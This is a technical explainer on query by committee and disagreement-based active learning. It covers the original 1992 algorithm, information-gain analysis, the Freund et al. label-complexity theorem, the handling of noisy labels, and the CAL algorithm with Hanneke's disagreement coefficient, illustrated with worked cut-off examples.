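# Query by committee: choosing what humans label by where models disagree

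## Why a learner should choose which items humans label

Query by committee is a method for choosing which items people label. Several models, each plausible given the evidence so far, predict a label for the same item, and a person labels it only if the predictions differ. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed the method in 1992. It belongs to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learning program (the "learner") chooses the items that people label. In passive learning, the usual arrangement, people label items drawn at random.

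A label is the answer that a human or another authority gives for one item, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan, or "the second reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. The oracle is the source of the labels, which may be a person, a laboratory measurement or a stand-in model. A query is a request to the oracle for one item's label.

Unlabeled items cost almost nothing to collect, since a microphone or a web crawler can gather millions of them, but labeling them can be slow and expensive. According to Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a minute of recorded speech takes about ten minutes to label word by word and nearly seven hours to label sound by sound, and marking the genes and diseases named in a biomedical article often takes a biologist with a doctorate. Labeling ImageNet, the collection of some 15 million pictures behind much of the progress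 in image recognition, took 48,940 crowd workers in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu (2023) in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Specialists can be far more expensive than crowd workers. An oncologist's labeling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and a single task can take several hours.

Much of this expense is wasted because most labels teach the model nothing. A spam filter that has already learned from ten thousand messages gains nothing from a label on one more obvious lottery scam, because it would have classified the message correctly anyway. This waste grows as training goes on. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes how nearly any item is informative at the start, but later the learner can discard most of what it sees.

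### Finding a cut-off on a line

In the simplest example of the effect, the items are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above a hidden cut-off have the label 1, and numbers below it have the label 0. The learner has to find the cut-off to within 1/1,000.

Each possible cut-off is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that assigns a label to every item. The hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far make up the version space. Here the version space is the gap between the highest number labeled 0 and the lowest number labeled 1, because the cut-off must lie there.

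Suppose the cut-off is at 0.3. A learner that chooses its queries starts with the midpoint, 0.5. The answer is 1, so the cut-off lies between 0 and 0.5. The learner then queries 0.25 and gets a 0, so the cut-off lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Queries at 0.375 and then 0.3125 both return 1, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each answer halves the interval that contains the cut-off, so after ten answers it is 1/1,024 wide.

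A passive learner gets its numbers at random, and a number helps only if it lands inside the gap. Once the gap has shrunk to 1/100, about 99 random numbers in every 100 fall outside it. The learner could infer their labels from those it already has, but someone still has to pay for them. Shrinking the gap to 1/1,000 this way takes on the order of 1,000 labels. For an error of ε, the passive learner needs about 1/ε labels and the binary search about log₂(1/ε). Dasgupta notes in *Two faces of active learning* that the active learner needs about 20 labels where the passive one needs a million.

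Freund and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. Labeling a number outside the gap has an expected information gain of zero, because its label is already certain. Labeling the midpoint has an expected gain of one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. Telling a thousand equally likely positions apart takes about ten bits, so ten queries is also close to the minimum.

Choosing which items to label means the learner needs fewer labels, but not fewer items. In Dasgupta's version, the learner cannot make up numbers and ask for their labels. It collects about 1/ε unlabeled numbers, sorts them, and searches among them, so it still needs roughly a thousand numbers but leaves most of them unlabeled.

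The example also assumes that the oracle never makes a mistake, that one of the hypotheses is exactly right, and that some item always splits the remaining hypotheses in half. Real problems rarely meet all three conditions. Zhu notes that exponential savings like these typically appear only when the set of hypotheses is fairly simple and the labels contain little noise.

### Streams and pools

How a learner chooses depends on how the items reach it. In the stream setting, they arrive one at a time, and the learner immediately either requests a label for each or discards it. In the pool setting, the learner has a large collection from the start. It scores and ranks every item, then asks humans to label the highest-ranked ones.

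Settles finds that pools are much more common than streams in applied work, but that streams can suit settings where memory or computing power is limited, such as mobile devices. With a pool, a team that has a budget for 300 labels takes the 300 top-ranked items. With a stream, the team has to fix a rule for accepting items in advance and can't be sure how many it will let through. But items arrive in a stream as often as they occur in the world, so common kinds of disagreement get more queries than rare ones. A ranking doesn't reflect how common an item is unless someone builds that in, and Settles reports the worry that it will use queries on outliers that resemble nothing else in the collection.

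In an older setting, the learner creates its own items. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, but it worked poorly because many of the generated images were hybrids that the human labelers could not read. The approach has worked better where an experiment supplies the label. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own experiments on yeast mutants. The label was whether the mutant grew, and the materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments.

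### One unsure model, or several that differ

The simplest rule for choosing which items to label, uncertainty sampling, uses one model and queries the items that model is least sure about. For a yes-or-no label, those are the items to which it gives a probability near one half. The rule can work well. In an example from Settles, a program learns to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it is right 81% of the time if it picks the posts by uncertainty sampling and 73% if it gets them at random.

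Query by committee instead uses a group of models, the committee, and their disagreement determines what to query. In most real problems the version space is far too large to write down, and the committee serves as a small sample of it. On the cut-off line, the two rules pick much the same point. A single model with its cut-off in the middle of the gap is least sure at the midpoint, which is also where the surviving hypotheses split most evenly.

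A single model's uncertainty and disagreement among models lead to different queries when the single model is confident but wrong. Dasgupta constructs a case with items in four clumps on a line. The two outer clumps hold 45% of the items each, and the two small clumps between them hold 5% each. A handful of random labels will probably all come from the outer clumps, so the model's first cut-off lands near the middle of the line, inside one of the small clumps. The learner requests labels for the items the model is least certain about, which are those close to the cut-off. Each answer moves the cut-off only slightly, so every later query also falls close by. The learner never requests labels from the other small clump, because the model is confident about it, and wrong. Its error stays at 5% however many more labels it gets, though a different cut-off would have given 2.5%. A learner that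 keeps every cut-off not yet ruled out avoids this problem. Its candidates include all the cut-offs between the two outer clumps, and because these disagree about the neglected clump, the learner requests labels there.

Asking for labels where one model is unsure has a second weakness, because a model can be unsure for two different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty to both. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data can remove it. Here, a dictionary would show that "kichwa" means head. Uncertainty about a fair toss is aleatoric, which means it lies in the item or its labels and remains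 however much the learner finds out.

Suppose a committee of ten models answers both questions. On the toss, all ten give heads a probability of 50%. On the word, five give "head" a probability of 95% and five give "tail" a probability of 95%. Both averages are 50%, so a learner that uses only the average cannot tell the questions apart and will keep requesting labels for coin tosses. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) therefore looks for items on which the average is uncertain but the individual models are confident. The paper tests this on an artificial data set with a block of random labels at the boundary between two classes. Selecting items by overall uncertainty did poorly there. Committees that only counted votes also did poorly, because a model that must vote on a coin toss will pick a side, and ten such votes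 look like real disagreement. A committee's advantage over a single model thus depends partly on how one measures its disagreement.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap heavily when the learner has one measurement of each item but separate cleanly when it has two, so what looked like chance came from a missing measurement. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about human labelers. When annotators give different answers because their guidelines are vague, people usually call the variation aleatoric uncertainty, but better guidelines would reduce it.

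*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. The proof uses a small construction in which all the training items come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden switch sets every label in another region. A single label from the second region is enough to identify the switch's setting, but even a million more from the first give no information about it. So it makes little sense to call uncertainty "reducible" without saying where the new data will come from. This is encouraging for a learner that can choose its queries, because the useful label exists and costs no more than any other.

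A committee's disagreement may not reveal its models' epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on a slightly noisy version of the problem. Their measured disagreement fell during training from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. All eight networks had converged on the same prediction, close to fifty-fifty, which is indistinguishable from a prediction about a coin toss. This result applies to networks whose training drives them toward one best answer. Young also analyzes a simple linear model that leaves many answers open, where disagreement depended on how widely the random starting values were spread. Disagreement didn't track epistemic uncertainty in either case, so agreement between models is not a reliable sign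 of knowledge.

### What the answers are for

So far the purpose of a query has been to train a better model, which is also its purpose in the theory of active learning. People still use queries this way. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system at Google Ads for recognizing advertisements that break the company's policies, a task where good labels are scarce and expensive. Choosing the examples by active learning cut the data needed to fine-tune a large language model (train an existing model further for the task) by orders of magnitude. The natural measure of success for this purpose is accuracy per label bought.

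Disagreement between models can also help people find wrong labels or outputs, even when no model is being trained. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used it to correct a test in which a program must pick the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as "bank" the institution or "bank" the riverside. The best language models now score around 95% on the corrected test, so errors in a few percent of the answer key are enough to determine which model ranks first. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and two of the three had to agree on the outcome. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer. This kind of work should be judged by how many errors it finds per hour of expert time and how many it misses, but counting corrections among the flagged items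 cannot measure how many were missed.

A third use of disagreement is to find faults in the instructions that the models follow. Large labeling projects often work from a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for applying it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, look for sentences that several language models label very differently under the same codebook, since the codebook may be ambiguous at that point or lack a rule. They take these cases to experts and use their input to revise the codebook, so one ruling can change the labels of many later items. When vague rules cause the disagreement, labeling more such sentences under the same rules may do little for a classifier, but the disagreement can show which passage of the codebook to rewrite.

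## The original algorithm and the proof that it saves labels

The original purpose of query by committee was to train an accurate model from few labels. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, describe a "teacher", a fixed rule that gives the correct yes-or-no label for any item, and "students", the models that try to learn the rule. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw an even number of students at random from the version space, so that each one fits every label so far.
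2. Go through a stream of random unlabeled items until one appears that half the students label "yes" and half label "no".
3. Ask the teacher for that item's label.
4. Discard every hypothesis that gives the item a different label, then return to step 1 with new students.

The reason for looking for an even split is that it makes the answer as informative as possible. Suppose a fraction F of the version space labels an item "yes" and the remaining 1−F labels it "no". If all the surviving hypotheses are equally likely, the answer will be "yes" with probability F, and its expected information gain in bits is

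H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1−F) log₂ (1−F).

A label provides one bit of information when the version space splits evenly over an item, but only 0.47 bits when it splits 10% to 90%. The version space is usually too complicated to compute F, the fraction that predicts a given label, so the algorithm uses a committee to estimate how even the split is. Two randomly drawn students disagree about the item with probability 2F(1−F), which is 50% for an even split and 18% for a split of 10% to 90%. A committee of two therefore selects some items with lopsided splits, but it selects evenly split items more often.

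### The high-low game

Seung and colleagues first analyze the search for a cut-off between 0 and 1, which they call the high-low game. Let V be the width of the gap that still contains the cut-off. A random number lands in the gap with probability V, and is then equally likely to be anywhere in it. H(F) averages 1/2 nat over those positions, so a random label yields V/2 nats on average. That is 0.5 nats at the start, but only 0.005 nats once the gap has shrunk to 1/100.

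A committee of two queries only numbers inside the gap and accepts each with probability 2F(1−F), so the average gain per query is a weighted one. With H(F) in nats and both integrals running from 0 to 1, it is

∫ 2F(1−F) H(F) dF ÷ ∫ 2F(1−F) dF = (7/36) ÷ (1/3) = 7/12 nat,

or about 0.84 bits. V has dropped out of the formula, so a query is worth as much late in the search as at the beginning. At this rate, about twelve queries narrow the gap to 1/1,000, compared with ten for exact halving.

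Larger committees get closer to one bit per query, but the improvement is small. A committee of four students that queries a label only when it splits two against two gains 37/60 nat, or 0.89 bits, per query. It also rejects more items, because only one in five numbers inside the gap splits it evenly, compared with one in three for a committee of two.

The search for a query also gets longer as learning proceeds. Two students disagree about a random number with probability V/3, so when the gap V is 1/1,000, the committee goes through about 3,000 numbers to find its next query. Seung and colleagues call this a practical drawback and suggest that algorithms constructing queries directly may do better in this respect.

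### From a line to many dimensions

The second problem in the 1992 paper is the perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each of an item's N features by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. With random items, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/α, where α is the number of labels per weight. With committee queries, it falls like e^(−Iα), where I is the information gain per query in nats.

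Both results follow from the information each label provides, because the logarithm of the error falls linearly with the information gained per weight. A random label provides less information as the error shrinks, in proportion to the error, so the passive learner must double its total number of labels to halve its error. A committee query provides a roughly constant amount of information, so the logarithm of the error falls at a constant rate and each halving takes a fixed number of extra labels, however small the error already is.

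Seung and colleagues derived these results with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't a rigorous proof. Their simulations agreed with the results. In the simulations, the committee did barely better than random choice at first, and its advantage appeared only as labels accumulated. The paper left open whether a constant information gain makes error fall exponentially for other kinds of model.

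### Informative queries that leave the error large

Gaining information with every query doesn't always lead to accurate predictions, as Freund and colleagues show with two high-low games played at once. Each item is a number marked either "game 1" or "game 2", with equal probability, and each game has its own hidden cut-off. The version space is a rectangle whose sides are the two remaining gaps. A learner that always queries the midpoint of game 1's remaining gap gains a full bit each time, the maximum possible, and halves the rectangle's area, but learns nothing about game 2.

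The error depends on the sum of the two sides, not on the area. If the learner predicts with a randomly chosen surviving hypothesis, its error is one sixth of that sum, or 1/3 at the start. Ten queries about game 1 reduce the error to just over 1/6, and more queries about game 1 cannot reduce it below 1/6. Five queries about each game yield the same ten bits but reduce the error to about 1%.

Information gain measures how much the learner finds out about the rule, but some of what it finds out may rarely matter for the items it will have to classify. Filtering a random stream avoids this problem, because the stream contains items from both games in the same proportions as the learner will see later. Once the gap in game 1 is 1/32 and the gap in game 2 is still 1, the students disagree about game 2 items 32 times as often, so nearly all the queries are about game 2. *Information, prediction,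 and query by committee* shows that a committee of two gains the same 0.84 bits per query however many such games run at once.

### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Freund and colleagues concerns a committee of two. It uses the VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is: the largest number of items that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. Suppose that the expected information gain of every query is at least g bits, whatever the earlier queries were. Then with probability at least 1−δ the algorithm stops with an error below ε, having looked at fewer than m₀ unlabeled items and requested fewer than n₀ labels, where

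m₀ = max{ 4d/(eδ), [160(d+1)/(gε)] × max(6, ln[80(d+1)/(εδ²g)])² }

n₀ = [10(d+1)/g] × ln(4m₀/δ).

The number of unlabeled items grows roughly as 1/ε, as it does in passive learning, but the number of labels grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε.

The proof compares the information in the labels the learner queries with the information in the labels of all m items it has seen. All m labels would give the learner at most about (d+1) log₂(em/d) bits, because a set of hypotheses with VC dimension d can label m items in at most (em/d)^d different ways. The n queried labels give it at least gn/2 bits with high probability. Since the queried labels are among the m labels, they can't contain more information than all m do. So n can grow only logarithmically with m, and the stretches of rejected items between queries must get longer.

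A long stretch without disagreement is evidence that the error is small. The theorem assumes that the correct rule was drawn at random from the same prior distribution (the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before any labels arrive) as the students. Given the labels so far, the correct rule is then another random draw from the version space, so a student is as likely to disagree with the correct rule about a random item as with another student. The algorithm can therefore estimate its error from how often the committee disagrees, and it stops after enough consecutive rejections. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 420 consecutive rejections to stop before the first query and about 2,060 after 3,700 queries.

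With d = 10, g = 0.672 and the same ε and δ, the theorem guarantees success with about 3,700 labels out of about 83 million unlabeled items. A classical bound that Freund and colleagues quote for labeling randomly chosen items gives about 82,800 labels. If the tolerated error is ten times smaller, the committee's bound rises only to about 4,100 labels, while the classical bound rises to about 1.1 million.

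These are loose upper limits. Much of the looseness comes from the closed formulas, which Freund and colleagues chose for simplicity. Solving the conditions in their proof numerically for the same case gives about 630 labels out of 2.2 million items. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks than for how many labels a project should plan for.

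### When each query is informative enough

The theorem applies only if g stays above zero, which must be proved separately for each kind of problem. Freund and colleagues prove it for a problem in which every item cuts the version space with a plane whose position along any given direction is uniformly random. The version space is then always convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The worst convex shape is two cones joined at their bases, and even for this shape a committee of two gains at least about 0.672 bits per query (exactly 1/9 + 7/(18 ln 2)) in any number of dimensions.

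The result is most useful in high dimensions, where labels for randomly chosen examples add very little information. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its equator, so a random cut usually cuts off a piece with almost no volume. Two random students both tend to lie near the equator, so a cut that separates them is likely to pass near it too and leave two sizable pieces.

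For the perceptron the guarantee is weaker. The learner first needs enough random labels to confine the correct weights to a cone around a known direction, and the items and the prior must both be close to uniformly distributed. The guaranteed gain is 0.672 bits multiplied by c^(5d), where d is the number of dimensions and c is the cosine of the largest angle between the cone's central direction and any weights inside it. With ten dimensions and an angle of 26 degrees, c is 0.9 and the gain falls to about 0.0035 bits. The theorem then gives a bound of about 900,000 labels, far worse than the bound for passive learning. The gain approaches 0.672 bits as the cone narrows, and Freund and colleagues argue that this figure applies to a broad class of smooth models once the version space is small. So the proof supports exponential improvement late in training, but it is little guide to how a project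 with only a few hundred labels will perform.

No such guarantee is possible for some distributions of items. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, place the items along a curve in a plane, where a straight line can separate any single item from all the rest. If the correct rule labels one item out of 1,000 "yes", a learner that can query only those items may have to try nearly all of them. If each item is equally likely to be the "yes", the first query yields only about 0.011 bits of information. If the learner could also query points it made up elsewhere in the plane, the number of queries would grow only as log(1/ε). A learner restricted to existing items needs further assumptions, such as uniform or Gaussian data, to get exponential savings with straight-line classifiers.

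Freund and colleagues point out that queries can also be uninformative when the version space is in two distant pieces. Suppose one piece holds 1% of the probability, the other holds 99%, and most items separate the two. The committee accepts only 2% of those items, but they can still make up most of its queries, and each one yields 0.08 bits of information. Freund and colleagues suspect this happens very rarely, but don't know what conditions produce it.

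### Drawing students from the version space

The theorem also assumes that the learner can draw random hypotheses that fit all the labels. This is hard even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. According to *Query by committee, linear separation and random walks* (Bachrach, Fine and Shamir, 2002), the straightforward method of drawing hypotheses at random and keeping those that fit takes exponential time. The paper recasts the task as sampling from a convex body, for which faster algorithms exist.

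*Query By Committee Made Real* (Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby, 2005) showed how to greatly reduce the number of dimensions of the convex body. To decide whether to query an item, the learner needs to know only how the surviving hypotheses label that item. With a uniform prior, it gets exactly the same probabilities from a slice of the version space, the part that lies in the span of the items labeled so far and the new one. After 100 labels the slice has at most 101 dimensions, even if each item is a photograph with 5,100 pixels. The learner samples from the slice with a random walk called hit and run. At each step it picks a random direction and jumps to a random point within the slice on the line through its current position in that direction. The proven bound on the number of steps is very large, but a few hundred to a few thousand were enough in the experiments. The calculation uses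 only inner products between items, so the learner can also learn curved boundaries by replacing these with a kernel, a function that measures similarity.

Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in 15 dimensions. After 120 labels, its error was about 0.7%, compared with about 6% for a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained on random labels. The committee's error halved roughly every 20 labels, close to the rate the theory predicts. It reached 1% after about 115 labels, far below the upper bound of about 5,500 that the closed formulas with g = 0.672 give for a problem of that dimension.

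The gain was smaller on real data. After 140 labels, the committee method's error in telling photographs of men from those of women was 3.6 percentage points lower than the support vector machine's. The two methods differed in their learning algorithms as well as in how they chose photographs to label. When Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues trained the support vector machine on the photographs the committee had chosen, it did better than with random ones but still worse than the committee method, so the choice of photographs explains only part of the difference. The last photographs the committee queried were overexposed or showed faces partly covered by scarves and sunglasses.

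### Wrong priors and wrong answers

The prior doesn't have to be exactly right. Freund and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a learner whose assumed prior understates the true probability of any set of hypotheses by at most a factor λ, provided that its queries remain informative under the assumed prior. The number of unlabeled items grows by a factor of about λ², but the number of labels increases only by an amount proportional to log λ. In the earlier example, if λ is 10, the bound rises from 3,700 labels to about 4,500, and from 83 million unlabeled items to about 13 billion. This may be tolerable where unlabeled items are nearly free. The result doesn't cover a learner that gives the correct hypothesis a probability of zero, because no λ is large enough to correct that error.

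Wrong labels do more damage, because the original algorithm permanently discards every hypothesis that conflicts with a label. Suppose the cut-off in the high-low game is at 0.3 and the oracle mistakenly answers 0 for the number 0.5. The learner now searches for the cut-off only between 0.5 and 1. Even if all later answers are correct, its estimate can approach 0.5 but never fall below it. The learner keeps misclassifying the numbers between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of all items, and no later query can reveal the mistake because the surviving hypotheses all agree about those numbers. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem.

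*Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018) penalizes hypotheses that conflict with an answer instead of eliminating them. Each conflict multiplies a hypothesis's probability by e^(−β), so a good hypothesis can regain probability after an occasional wrong label. A large β comes close to the original rule, while a small β makes each answer change the probabilities less. The correct hypothesis no longer has to be a random draw from the prior. It only needs a prior probability above zero.

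Dasgupta and Tosh prove that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the probability of the correct one converges to 1 if β is small enough and the right answer to every question is more likely than any particular wrong one. With eleven possible answers, a labeler who gives the right one 10% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time is reliable enough. But a labeler who usually gives the same wrong answer to some kind of item violates the condition, however accurate they are on other items. In simulations with random label errors, committee queries beat random choice at every noise level Dasgupta and Tosh tried, and smaller values of β worked better as the noise increased.

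The method also extends to answers more complicated than a class. In one application the learner groups animals into clusters, shows an expert the grouping of a few of them and lets the expert correct one mistake, for instance by putting the dolphin with the whale. The learner queries with a probability equal to the fraction of details on which two random hypotheses differ, because they nearly always differ in some detail and querying every time would be wasteful. Dasgupta and Tosh also tested the method on ordinary classification of handwritten digits, where 1,250 chosen labels gave the same error as 2,500 random ones, a useful saving but far from an exponential one.

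### When no hypothesis is right

All these guarantees assume that some hypothesis in the set is correct. Sollich and Saad, in *Learning from queries for maximum information gain in imperfectly learnable problems*, study a case where none is. The teacher gives yes-or-no answers, while the student can only fit a straight-line function to them. Queries chosen to reveal the most about the teacher leave the student with a higher error than random items do, and in general the student doesn't reach its best possible performance even with unlimited labels. These queries cluster near the teacher's boundary, where the answer changes from no to yes, and the student fits a line that is too steep for the other items. Queries chosen to reveal the most about the best student helped, but their relative advantage over random items faded as the number of labels grew.

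Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyze the problem more generally, for numerical predictions. They split a model's error into the error that even the best available hypothesis would make, the error from failing to find that hypothesis, and an interaction between the two that can increase or reduce the total. Their upper bound on the error is multiplied by the largest ratio between how common a kind of item is in use and how common it is in the training data. If a kind of item makes up 10% of the cases in use but only 1% of the queries, that factor is at least ten. A lopsided selection of items can still lead the learner to an exactly right hypothesis if there is one, but otherwise the selection affects which wrong hypothesis the learner settles on. Tang and colleagues add terms to the selection rule that favor representative items and errors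 that offset each other, and in their experiments this worked better than maximizing information gain alone.

Another response is to relax the requirement that a committee member fit every label. In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) use small decision trees, which classify an item through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Their committee consists of every tree whose combined score for errors and size is within a set margin of the best one, and trees with better scores get more weight in the vote. An algorithm can list all of these trees because they are small, so the learner doesn't have to sample. Nguyen and colleagues found that this committee learned faster than one made of randomly varied trees, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy. Their artificial test favors it, since only two of the 20 features matter there and randomly built trees often miss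 them, but they also report gains on real data sets. A wider margin doesn't help if small trees are poorly suited to the problem. When the true labels instead followed a diagonal boundary, which small trees can only approximate in steps, every member of both committees was wrong in the same basic way.

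## Querying every item still in dispute

Query by committee needs a prior over the hypotheses and a way to draw random ones that fit the labels. In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a simpler method, now known as CAL after their initials, that needs neither. The learner goes through a stream of unlabeled items and queries an item if any two hypotheses in the version space give it different labels. If they all give it the same label, the learner accepts that label without a query. Hanneke (2011) notes in *Activized Learning* that this is the least one can expect of a reasonable active learner. CAL never queries a label it could have worked out, but it doesn't look for especially informative items.

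Here is CAL running on a stream of ten numbers to find a cut-off on a line. As before, the hidden cut-off is at 0.3, and numbers at or above it have the label 1.

| Item | Cut-offs still possible | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 to 1 | queries, gets 1 |
| 0.81 | 0 to 0.62 | infers 1 |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.62 | queries, gets 0 |
| 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.62 | queries, gets 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.15 to 0.44 | infers 0 |
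| 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.44 | queries, gets 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.41 | infers 1 |
| 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.41 | queries, gets 0 |
| 0.93 | 0.26 to 0.41 | infers 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.26 to 0.41 | infers 1 |

Five labels leave the cut-off between 0.26 and 0.41, the same range a passive learner would have reached with all ten. This is true of CAL in general, as Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) explain in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. If the labels contain no mistakes and one hypothesis is exactly right, that hypothesis stays in the version space. Any label on which the whole version space agrees must therefore be correct, and requesting it would rule out no hypotheses.

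The learner can apply the rule without listing the version space. Dasgupta describes a version that trains an ordinary classifier twice on all the labels so far, once with the new item labeled "yes" and once with it labeled "no". If both runs fit every label, the item is in dispute and the learner queries it. If only one run succeeds, the label used in that run must be correct. This requires a training procedure that finds a perfect fit whenever one exists.

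### The region of disagreement

The region of disagreement of a set of hypotheses V, written DIS(V), consists of the items on which at least two of the hypotheses give different labels. At the end of the table, it is the interval from 0.26 to 0.41. CAL queries an item exactly when it falls in this region, so the probability of the region is also the chance that the next item will need a label. CAL saves labels only if the region shrinks quickly.

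Hypotheses can all be nearly right and still disagree about a great deal. Suppose the correct rule labels each of 1,000 equally common items "no", and there are 1,000 rival rules, each of which labels a different single item "yes". Every rival has an error of only 0.1%, but together they put every item in dispute. Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007 to measure how severe this effect is:

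θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

Here h\* is the hypothesis with the lowest error, which is the correct rule if the set contains it. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a random item differently. The ball B(h\*, r) is the set of all hypotheses within distance r of h\*, and P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) is the probability that a random item is in dispute among them. The supremum (sup) is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches as r varies. If θ is 5, the hypotheses that each differ from h\* on at most 1% of items have at most 5% of items in dispute among them.

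In the example with 1,000 rivals, setting r to 0.001 brings all of them into the ball, and the ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000. *Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010) shows that the coefficient never exceeds the number of hypotheses, so 1,000 is about the worst value possible for a set of that size.

For cut-offs on a line with evenly spread numbers, θ is 2. The ball of radius r contains the cut-offs within r of the correct one on either side. They disagree about a stretch of length 2r, and dividing by r gives 2, however small r is.

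Intervals are harder. The correct rule labels numbers "yes" between two unknown ends, a distance w apart, and "no" everywhere else. If r is smaller than w, a hypothesis in the ball can have either end shifted by up to r in either direction, so the disputed numbers form two stretches of length 2r and the ratio is 4. Once r reaches w, the ball also includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because even one that misses the correct interval entirely has an error of only about w. Every number is then in dispute and the ratio is 1/r, which is largest at r = w. The coefficient is therefore max(1/w, 4), as Hanneke calculates. It is 4 for an interval that covers 30% of the line and 100 for one that covers 1%.

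For linear classifiers, θ depends strongly on how the items are distributed. If the boundary passes through the origin and the items are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is of order √d. Wiener and colleagues restate Hanneke's result that it lies within a factor of four of π√d. Two boundaries at a small angle to each other disagree about a thin wedge of items, while tilting one boundary by that angle in every direction sweeps out a thin band around the equator. Because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies within about 1/√d of its equator, the band contains about 2.5√d times as many items as a single wedge. In 100 dimensions, θ is therefore about 25.

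The coefficient also stays finite under weaker conditions than a uniform distribution on a sphere. According to Wiener and colleagues, it is enough that the items have a bounded density on a bounded region and that the correct boundary crosses this region at a point where the density is continuous. Its value can then vary greatly depending on the correct boundary.

### Halving the disputed region

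In the realizable case, where one hypothesis in the set is perfect, Dasgupta gives CAL's label complexity as roughly

θ · d · log(1/ε)

up to further logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and ε the target error. A passive learner needs on the order of d/ε labels. CAL therefore gets an exponential saving whenever θ is finite, which is surprising for a method that makes no attempt to pick good queries.

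Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz give a short proof for a finite set of hypotheses, using a batch version of CAL. Let Δ be the fraction of items in dispute. The correct rule is in the version space, so a surviving hypothesis can be wrong only about disputed items. If its overall error exceeds Δ/(2θ), it is wrong on more than 1/(2θ) of the disputed items, and each query has at least that chance of eliminating it. A batch of about 2θ queries times a logarithmic factor, which accounts for all the hypotheses at once, will very probably eliminate every hypothesis with an error that large.

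The remaining hypotheses are all within Δ/(2θ) of the correct rule. By the definition of θ, they disagree on at most θ times that distance, or Δ/2. Each batch therefore halves the disputed region, and log₂(1/ε) batches reduce it below ε. For infinite hypothesis sets, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

Suppose the cut-off is at one of 1,000 positions and the target is an error below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The proof uses ten batches of 49 queries, or 490 labels. If all the remaining cut-offs are equally likely, a query drawn at random from the gap yields half a nat of information on average, so CAL itself needs only about 14 labels. As with the committee theorem, the bound is more useful for predicting how the number of labels grows than for estimating the number itself.

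For linear classifiers on the sphere, θ·d·log(1/ε) is of order d^1.5 · log(1/ε). With 100 dimensions and a target error of 1%, it is about 11,500, compared with 10,000 for the passive formula d/ε. At a target error of 0.01%, it is about 23,000, compared with a million. Both formulas leave out constants, so the point at which CAL starts to need fewer labels is approximate, but here too the large savings come late in training.

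Hanneke also proves a lower bound for a version of CAL, which shows that the upper bound, including its dependence on θ, can't generally be improved by more than constants and logarithmic factors without changing the algorithm. Wiener and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the smallest subset of the labels that leaves the same version space as all of them. For a cut-off, this subset has two members, the nearest labeled number on each side. For an interval with at least one known "yes", it has at most four. CAL's queries always include enough labels to reproduce the version space, so CAL uses at least as many labels as this subset contains, and Wiener and colleagues prove that it doesn't use many more. They conclude that, where passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, CAL needs exponentially fewer exactly when θ, computed over radii above r, grows no faster than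 a power of log(1/r) as r shrinks.

### Before the first positive example

In an interval problem where every label so far is "no", the smallest subset of labels that reproduces the version space is the whole set, because each "no" rules out a tiny interval that no other label rules out. Every new number is still in dispute for the same reason, so CAL queries each one and does no better than passive learning until one turns out to be a "yes".

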